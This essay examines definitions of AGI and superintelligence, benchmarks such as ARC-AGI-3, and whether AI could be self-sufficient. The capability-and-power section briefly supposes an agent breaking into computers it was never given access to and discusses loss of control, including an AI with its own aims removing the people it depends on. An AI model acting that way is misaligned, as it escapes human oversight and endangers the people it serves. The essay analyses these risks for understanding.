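# Whether artificial general intelligence would quickly become self-sufficient, and what would show that a machine is smarter than people

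## The two questions and the words they depend on

On 20 November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Two days later, the entrepreneur Elon Musk wrote that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reported. In a post that NDTV (2026) reproduced, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no car yet drives itself in all conditions and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

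That exchange raises two questions. One is whether a machine is smarter than people, which depends on what it can work out and learn, in how many fields, and compared with whom. The other is whether it could do without people. AI systems, together with their machines and infrastructure, would count as self-sufficient if they could keep running and multiplying with no people left to help. The answers can differ. A dandelion survives without human help but has no intelligence, while Claude, however intelligent it is, runs in data centres that people power, cool and repair. LeCun offered driving and robots as evidence about intelligence, but they also bear on self-sufficiency, because without people, machines would have to deliver and fit their own spare parts.

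People conflate the two questions because a short inference seems to connect them. If a system solves problems as well as people do, and keeping machines running is a set of problems, then the system should soon be able to keep itself running. That conclusion may be right, but it depends on further premises about factories, robots and time. No mathematical result establishes those premises, and the usual terms are vague enough to make them easy to miss.

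### Models, systems and agents

The AI in these debates is nearly always a deep-learning model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. Such a model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets its strength. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. For a language model, the task is mostly to predict the next word of a passage. Whatever the model learns of grammar or chemistry is stored in its weights, not written in as rules by developers. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance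 by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs (code that runs, a sum that comes out right) and penalises bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The result is a large file of numbers, which does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips and gives it an input. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computing power each time. Bengio and colleagues credit these "reasoning systems" with much of the recent progress in mathematics, coding and science.

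A model is also distinct from the products built on it. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps. To build one, developers give a model tools such as memory, a browser and the use of a computer, and add code that calls the model repeatedly so that it plans, acts, takes in the result and plans again. If someone asks about trains to Leeds, a chatbot returns a timetable, while an agent could open the railway's website, choose a seat and pay for it.

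### Benchmarks, harnesses and human baselines

Most claims that a machine has overtaken people rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To run one, testers wrap the model in a harness, the software that supplies its memory, tools and instructions during the test. (Outside testing, developers tend to call such software scaffolding.) The harness can change the score a great deal, so quoting a score without naming the harness leaves out part of the result. For example, ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize, puts an agent into unfamiliar environments without instructions in words, so it has to find out the goal by trial. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on this benchmark with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's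 reasoning state between requests.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. "Better than people" means little until somebody says which people and how much practice they had. ARC Prize measured people and found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human. LeCun gave a group and an amount of practice when he said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, but that was a remark, not a measurement. Researchers at Google DeepMind suggested in 2023 grading AI systems on a ladder from "No AI" to "Superhuman", but Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, from 2024, notes that their paper specified neither the tasks nor how to establish the human skill levels for comparison.

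High scores can also overstate how useful a system is. Systems often do well in tests before release and worse in real conditions, which Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Some benchmarks are out of date or cover a narrow set of tasks, and sometimes the test questions were in the training data, so a high score may reflect memory. The gap is a problem because AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy, an unevenness often called jaggedness. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites 2024 models that solved complex physics problems but could not reliably count the r's in "strawberry". That example is dated, but the unevenness has lasted longer. According to NDTV, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, still described models in October 2026 as superhuman in specific fields but struggling with tasks that people find fairly straightforward.

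### A short history of "AGI"

Early AI researchers wanted to build machines with general ability, and some expected to do it soon. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would before long read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997, when Mark Gubrud discussed the implications of fully automated military production and operations, so its first use already concerned machines that run an industry. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel reintroduced the phrase around 2002, and it then caught on.

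The term caught on as a protest. After Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, some researchers thought their field was focusing too much on single games and tasks. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that the new term was an attempt to get back to the original goal. Goertzel remembers that goal being unwelcome in the 1990s. He told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was seen as "a nutcase". Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, thought the term insulted everyone else in the field. She points out that some of the supposedly narrow work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field advance.

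Roboticists had known since 1988 of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and vice versa. As robots kept failing at tasks such as doing laundry and turning doorknobs, Mitchell says, the common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world. Minsky had described a machine that could grease a car. Later definitions required mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. For the question of self-sufficiency, this is the most important change in the term's meaning, because a system could fully meet the later definition and still be unable to change a fuse.

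Since then, people have disagreed about more than robots. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of jobs, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet first. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that there is no general intelligence, natural or artificial, only different abilities that can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. The AGI Society observed that when two executives, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that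 AGI was here, neither named a definition or a test.

Choosing among these criteria requires argument, so for now "AGI" will loosely mean an AI system that matches people across a very wide range of tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) objects to such phrases because "human-level" doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. The term also leaves open whether the tasks include ones that need a body. A claim that depends on any of these points needs its own definition.

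### Superintelligence

Superintelligence is a higher bar. The word refers to an AI system that far exceeds the best people, or all of them together, in nearly every field of thought. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". It uses "savant" for a system that beats people by as much in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold.

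A system's level of ability is separate from its breadth. Musser's examples are calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. In ordinary talk, people now conflate the two. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, or something else, such as consciousness.

Bostrom's wording limits what either side of the November exchange could establish. A proof, however hard, is a result in one field, and a savant might have produced it. But "virtually all" allows for exceptions. The 2021 paper gives the example of a hypothetical superintelligence that beats people in 17 of 20 domains, so bad driving alone would not disqualify a system, even if driving counts as a domain of thought.

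The phrase "the best people, or all of them together" also covers a wide range. Outdoing the whole chemical profession, whose members divide the labour and have built up habits of checking one another's work, is much harder than outdoing the best living chemist. *Keep the Future Human* uses the larger comparison when it describes systems that could supplant companies, nations or a whole civilisation. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls AGI too vague to be useful and prefers superintelligence as a marker. That seems right only for the extreme case, where a system is so vastly ahead at everything that people would stop arguing over criteria. If a system were ahead in mathematics but behind at cooking, the word "superintelligence" would be as contestable as "AGI".

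### Capability, deployment and power

People arguing about AI also confuse capability, deployment and power. Capability is what a system could do if somebody set it to work. A translation program on a phone has the capability to turn a Japanese menu into English even when nobody is using it. Deployment is what people have put a system in charge of. A supermarket may let a simple forecasting program place the nightly milk order, but not the much more capable chatbot on the manager's phone. Power is what a system can make happen. A traffic light is little more than a timer and three lamps, but it can stop a whole street of cars because drivers obey it and the police fine those who don't.

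*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) treats capability as potential whose effects depend on the organisations, infrastructure, markets and rules around it. It is concerned with productivity, since a better model does not by itself make a firm produce more, but the same reasoning applies to power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar point about people. Humans can plan, experiment and cooperate in ways that other species cannot, and these abilities helped them build Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider. But they also relied on inherited culture and technology, without which even a brilliant physicist could not build a collider alone.

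Someone who says "it is smarter than we are, so it could run the power grid" starts from a system's capability in one field, perhaps mathematics, and assumes it is capable in another. They also assume that somebody will connect the system to the switches, that the switches will respond, and that crews will go out in storms to put the lines back up. Any of these assumptions may hold, but the system's ability in mathematics is not evidence for them.

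The distinction has limits, though. People hand more work to systems that do well, so capability tends to lead to deployment. Deployment doesn't strictly limit power either, because an agent that is good at finding flaws in software might get into machines that nobody gave it access to. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in a competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also discuss "loss of control", meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and judged at the start of 2026 that the systems of the day lacked the capabilities for it. Even an agent that got into every computer on earth could dig, carry and repair only what those computers can. So while being smarter than people is a matter of capability, being able to do without them depends largely on power over physical things.

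### Forecasts, contracts and risk

Forecasts, contracts, regulation and risk policy all depend on these distinctions. Turner said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, and Musk announced its arrival the following month; without a shared criterion, nobody can say which of them was wrong. Sam Altman of OpenAI conceded in 2024 that two people would probably not agree even on the year in which AGI arrived. Such disagreement is a problem for contracts, because a clause that grants or ends a right when AGI arrives needs a test that opposing lawyers would read the same way. Regulators have the same problem, and the computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions is "simply impossible". *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes basing risk policy on particular capabilities, such as expert-level virology or fully autonomous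 AI research, since a system might endanger national security and still be unable to fold clothes. Self-sufficiency also affects risk. As long as AI needs people for its electricity and repairs, people keep some means of stopping it, and an AI system with aims of its own would damage its own prospects by getting rid of them.

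## Definitions of general intelligence as an ability

Several definitions from the research literature give "smarter than people" a stricter meaning. Four of them treat general intelligence as an ability that a system has to some degree, whatever work it does. They come from the theory of computation, research on how machines learn, the psychology behind IQ tests, and a grading scheme by Google DeepMind. Each describes a different ability, so a result that proves a machine smarter than people under one definition may be almost no evidence under another.

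### Success in every computable environment

Shane Legg, who helped to revive the phrase AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter looked for what psychologists' and AI researchers' definitions of intelligence had in common. Their summary, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

They then turned that sentence into mathematics. An agent and an environment exchange signals in turn. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money won is the reward. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but an intelligent player would keep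 count and switch if the coins turned out to be biased. The measure adds up how well an agent does in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E

Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence". π is the agent, defined here as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally, and the remaining term sets their weights. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description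 has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more elaborate formula for the kth number, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but an IQ test would mark 58 wrong. Legg and Hutter conclude that a preference for simple explanations is part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

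By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue ranks near the bottom, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue scores very little on anything else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would rank above it. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would do, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. A machine could therefore beat people on this measure without being better at anything people care about.

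Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one for its job requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. Researchers can approximate the measure by testing an agent in randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning it into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can approach the true value but never reach it in a finite time.

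A worse problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer whose language fixes all the lengths. Switching to another machine changes any length by at most the size of a translator between the two, but each bit of difference halves or doubles a weight, so a 20-bit translator can shift weights by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching machines could change how agents rank, though they expected little effect on highly capable agents as long as the machines were simple.

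Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how large the effect can be. They describe an environment in which one first action brings full reward for ever and any other brings none, and they choose the weights so that this environment has 99.9% of the total. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever its other abilities. They prove that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some choice of machine brings its score as close to the maximum as you like. AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its own machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

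Leike and Hutter themselves call the contrived machines in these proofs unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. One attempt to rank machines by how easily they can imitate one another failed because no stable ranking exists. So a developer who wanted to prove superiority under this definition would have to name a reference machine in advance, draw a large sample of environments from it, and test people on the same sample. Even then, the result might not hold for another reference machine.

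### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark, thinks that AI research has focused too much on skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a high score at a task known in advance reveals little about intelligence, because developers can get one by writing the solution into the program or by supplying so much practice data that the system has already met something close to every situation. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, players below champion level needed only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

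Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a stated range of tasks. His full formula averages over tasks and possible courses of training, and it weights each task by how much the tester values it. Leaving those details aside, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before practice begins. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during practice, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when doing well in the test requires more beyond what the system started with or gained from practice.

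Suppose two systems learn a new card game, and each then wins 80 of 100 test games, a skill of 0.8. System A practised for 10 games and system B for 100. Both start with priors of 0.2 and face a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and each practice game offers information worth 0.03 of the solution. A's experience is 10 × 0.03 = 0.3, so its result is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. B's experience is 100 × 0.03 = 3, so its result is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 3) = 0.125. (B's experience can exceed 1 because Chollet counts a piece of information again each time a slow learner fails to absorb it.) The two systems would tie on a leaderboard, but by this measure A is more than six times as intelligent. Giving both the same generalisation difficulty even favours B, since the test would hold fewer surprises after 100 practice games and B's difficulty would probably be lower than A's.

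System C might also win 80 games if an engineer typed a finished strategy into it. But C would then contain everything the test required from the start, so the test's generalisation difficulty for C would be 0, and so would C's measured intelligence. In Chollet's view, the wins would reflect only the engineer's intelligence.

Legg and Hutter would judge such cases differently. They discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, a machine that can carry on any conversation by looking up answers in an impossibly large table. If a machine like that succeeded in a huge range of environments, they would call it intelligent however it worked. They also leave the amount of computation out of the definition, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. The two definitions are closer on learning from few examples,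 because an agent that learns quickly collects more reward in an unfamiliar environment and so scores higher on Υ too.

Chollet's formula also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly either. He offers it as a guide for building tests. He argues that a fair comparison between machines and people should list the prior knowledge it assumes, and should assume only what developmental psychologists think infants are born with: some grasp of objects, of agents that pursue goals, of small numbers and of basic geometry. It should use no words or learned symbols, and the machine's developers should not know the tasks beforehand. He tried to design the ARC puzzles to meet these requirements.

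*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet could agree, since he says that many definitions may be valid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more serious objection for anyone who relies on ARC scores. A benchmark built around one kind of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle. ARC results therefore support a claim about general intelligence only to the extent that the puzzles represent everything else people learn.

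To prove that a system is smarter than people in Chollet's sense, a developer would have to show that it reaches human skill on unfamiliar tasks with no more practice or built-in knowledge than the people had. The knowledge requirement is very hard to verify for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

### The abilities that psychologists test

Psychologists studied general ability differently, by giving people many different mental tests and using statistics to find which skills go together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of such work, sorts human cognition into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, with narrower ones beneath them. *AI Evaluation* (2014) noted that the broad abilities roughly match the subfields of AI, but asked whether anyone was ready to test machines for abilities instead of tasks.

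Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, made the theory into a scorecard. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The scorecard has ten abilities worth ten points each, and 100 points means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
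| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and updating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping what was recently learned | 0 | 0 |
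| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, writing, reaction and comparison | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The totals show fast progress, but the scores for individual abilities are more informative. Both models scored zero for storing new memories, which includes recalling the gist of a film or keeping to a correction made last week. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics because the scorecard stops at what an educated adult might know, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score. The definition can therefore show that a machine matches people in every area, but the scorecard cannot measure how far a machine surpasses them. These scores also don't indicate how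 well GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, would do.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. They also leave out specialised professional know-how, and say that the score does not directly predict automation.

Long before this scorecard, Legg and Hutter had objected to giving machines tests designed for people. Such tests assume that the test taker is not just a collection of special programs for answering test questions, which is safe to assume of a person, or even an ape, but not of a computer. People's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, so a modest sample of questions is a fair guide to their other abilities. A machine's abilities may not be correlated in this way. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by testing many narrow abilities separately, and by specifying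 kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so that testers can bring new ones. That makes it harder to prepare for the test, but it doesn't establish that good performance extends to abilities outside the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that neither their definition nor Chollet's settles whether it is enough for a system to do well when somebody prompts it.

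Google DeepMind took a similar approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). The paper proposes a taxonomy of the important aspects of human cognition, which an AGI system should be able to match. DeepMind's stated reason is that, without measurements, it is hard for researchers to communicate progress and for policymakers to design rules. DeepMind describes the taxonomy as a further step after "Levels of AGI", the scale that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023.

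### Breadth and level as separate scales

In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues grade systems on performance and generality, without a theory of what the mind is made of. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions: performance is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. They modelled their approach, as *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) explains, on the scale that engineers use to grade self-driving cars, and intended it to give people a common language.

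The result is a table with two columns, narrow and general, and six rows, numbered from 0 to 5. In order, the rows are No AI, Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better), Competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), Expert (the 90th percentile of skilled adults), Virtuoso (the 99th percentile) and Superhuman (better than every person). The version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow Virtuoso systems and marks the general Virtuoso cell "not yet achieved".

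*Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out the principles behind the table. A system is judged by how well it performs, not by how it does so or whether it is conscious. The tasks should have real-world value, whether economic, social or artistic. A system can qualify without being put to use, because legal or ethical obstacles might prevent its use. A general system must also be able to do metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill.

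A proof that no mathematician could have found would belong in the bottom row of the narrow column, but the table is less clear about where narrow ends and general begins. *Defining AI Agents* reports a critique by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who object that the table makes generality a yes-or-no matter. They propose five levels of generality to capture differences such as that between a system that is expert at 30 tasks and one that is expert at 3,000.

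Under the scheme, proof would be results at a stated percentile of skilled adults on a broad list of valuable tasks, including learning something new. The original paper did not supply the list, so two honest testers could put the same system in different cells. *Unsocial Intelligence* notes that Morris and colleagues are willing to revise their definition as measurement improves. A revisable definition seems reasonable for a shared vocabulary but awkward for a contract or a law.

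### Whether any intelligence is general

These definitions matter only if general intelligence exists. LeCun, who answered Musk's announcement in November 2026, had already argued that people are specialists and that "general" is the wrong word for them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, contains the fullest version of this argument.

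Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It implies that any two methods of searching for the best solution do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. To illustrate the idea, suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to predict a third. Of the eight possible three-digit sequences, a program that always repeats the second digit is right in four, and so is a program that always predicts its opposite. Neither can do better than chance unless some sequences are more likely than others. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a definition covering everything computable describes something nobody could build.

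The no free lunch theorem gives every conceivable problem the same weight, including patternless noise, and rules out only a method that beats all others on average across all of them. Legg and Hutter answered the objection based on this theorem in 2007 by pointing out that their measure of intelligence gives simple environments more weight. Chollet adds that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, so the problems that arise in it are nothing like a uniform sample. The theorem therefore leaves open whether one system could be good at every kind of problem that the world tends to produce.

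Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among an infinite number of tasks, each task's share goes to zero. Training a model on several tasks at once can even make it worse at each of them when the tasks compete for its capacity. They sum this up by saying that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. But they make an exception for systems that specialise internally, for instance by sending different questions to different parts of themselves, as some existing models do. Such a system would still look from the outside like one AI with many abilities, so the argument is more about how to build a broad system than whether one can exist.

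Goldfeder and colleagues and Chollet all think that human intelligence is specialised. Goldfeder and colleagues say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better. Chollet gives a more telling example. People are remarkably good at finding a short round trip through a small number of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules. The two puzzles look almost the same, but finding long routes was never much use to our ancestors. People can also pack flat shapes well and solid ones less well, and they are effectively unable to pack shapes in four dimensions.

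In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis argues that a brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Musk sided with Hassabis. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough time, memory or attention, and that within real limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write that people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

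LeCun's side has the better argument on that point. A home computer from 1985 with endless memory and time could also compute anything computable, so the property Hassabis names can't be what makes brains special. But Goldfeder and colleagues go too far the other way when they describe human adaptability as limited to the tasks we evolved for. Evolution did not prepare anyone for linear algebra or the piano, and Chollet finds it remarkable that people can learn both. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna but can also swim and climb Everest, though they would fail on the surface of Venus. On this view, generality is a matter of degree and is always relative to some range of tasks.

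If that is right, anyone who claims that a machine has overtaken people needs to say over which range of tasks it is ahead, but doesn't need to show that it is general in an absolute sense. Chollet would use the range of tasks that matter to people, because it is the only one we can currently assess. Goldfeder and colleagues think this aims too low. They propose the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which is the capacity to learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do at all. They would measure it by how fast the system learns.

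Goldfeder and colleagues do not define "useful", a gap in their proposal that they partly concede. They also criticise OpenAI's definition because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but their own definition seems to have the same problem. Speed of learning is easy to measure on one task, but testing it across "anything people can do" still requires somebody to choose a sample of tasks.

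### A fast learner that knows nothing

Suppose a new learning system has had no exposure to words or arithmetic and starts with roughly what an infant knows about objects, quantities and space. It nevertheless needs only a tenth of the practice that adults need to learn an unfamiliar task. Testers name a reference machine in advance, generate ten thousand environments, and find that the system collects far more reward in them than people do.

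A system might learn new skills superbly but start out knowing no facts and unable to read, write or calculate. Legg and Hutter's measure would rank it above people, at least on the chosen reference machine and as far as a sample can show. It would also pass Chollet's test, since it reaches the same skill as people with less experience and no more built-in knowledge. It would fail on the scorecard of Hendrycks and colleagues, where the three abilities it lacks alone carry 30 of the 100 points. It would also miss the higher rows of the general column in "Levels of AGI", because on the day of the test it performs worse than an unskilled adult at nearly every task of practical value.

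Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions by whether a system must already be able to do things or only be able to learn them. Whether the newcomer counts as generally intelligent depends on which kind of definition is used. Legg and Hutter raised the same puzzle about a young child, who may learn faster than an adult but be able to do much less. After a few months with good teachers and a library, the newcomer might pass all four tests, although its ability to learn would not have changed.

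## Tests by work, income and everyday tasks

Many people who ask whether a machine has caught up with us judge it as an employer would, by what it gets done, regardless of how it acquired the ability. A system that learns quickly but cannot yet read would be of little use to an employer on its first day.

### Jobs and cups of coffee

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Sample jobs in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. The Foresight Institute quotes his suggestion that progress be measured by the fraction of jobs machines can do. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute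 concerned with AI risk, ranks the employment test as more demanding than Goertzel's test, in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree as a human student would.

A fraction is more useful than a pass or a fail, but it depends on whether job titles or workers are counted. A machine that could replace every cashier would cover one job title among hundreds, but millions of American workers. A collection of machines that each do one job could also score well, though none of them would be general. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that could be taught any of thousands of jobs, so such a collection would not have satisfied him.

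The coffee test is much narrower. In 2007 Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in a stranger's home, and others, according to MIRI, turned the prediction into a test. The robot has to find the kitchen, search the cupboards for coffee, and work out how to use an unfamiliar machine. The Foresight Institute treats the coffee test as a special case of Nilsson's test.

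A language model would fail the coffee-making test because it has no arms, however intelligent it was. A fairer version would have the AI and a person each control the same robot in the same kitchen, the person by remote control. If the person made coffee and the AI didn't, the robot's hardware could not explain the AI's failure.

### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". This is close to Nilsson's test but sets a threshold. "Outperform" means that matching people is not enough, and "highly autonomous" excludes systems that need constant supervision. When the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, it succeeded but needed such supervision. He told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia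 CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that he had to sit there "babysitting it for three hours".

The word "most" is ambiguous because the charter doesn't specify whether to count job titles, hours or wages. Around the start of 2026, the writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 met the charter's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, replied that the model still couldn't do some useful mental work that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine. Even a dozen such failures wouldn't refute a claim about most work. Her example is stronger evidence against the model meeting the Wikipedia definition she also quotes, which requires AI to match people at "virtually all" cognitive tasks.

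The argument started again with GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) answered that the public evidence did not show Astra was better than people at most economically valuable work.

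### The Microsoft contract

For several years a good deal of money depended on the term "AGI", because a contract clause said that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from 2019, when OpenAI spoke of licensing its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

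The charter's wording was too loose for a contract. In December 2024 The Information reported that an agreement from the previous year defined AGI by profit instead. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

A profit threshold is a number, but profit depends on the market as much as on the machine. Two companies with equally capable systems could undercut each other until neither earned much. Halperin thinks competition between OpenAI and Anthropic may leave them like Uber and Lyft, which make money but are not as profitable as Google. The reported clause also referred to the ability to generate profits, so someone would have had to judge that ability before the money came in.

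OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, at Microsoft's expense. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration, but the announcement gave no criterion for the panel to apply (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service would last until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so a declaration was worth less to OpenAI than before.

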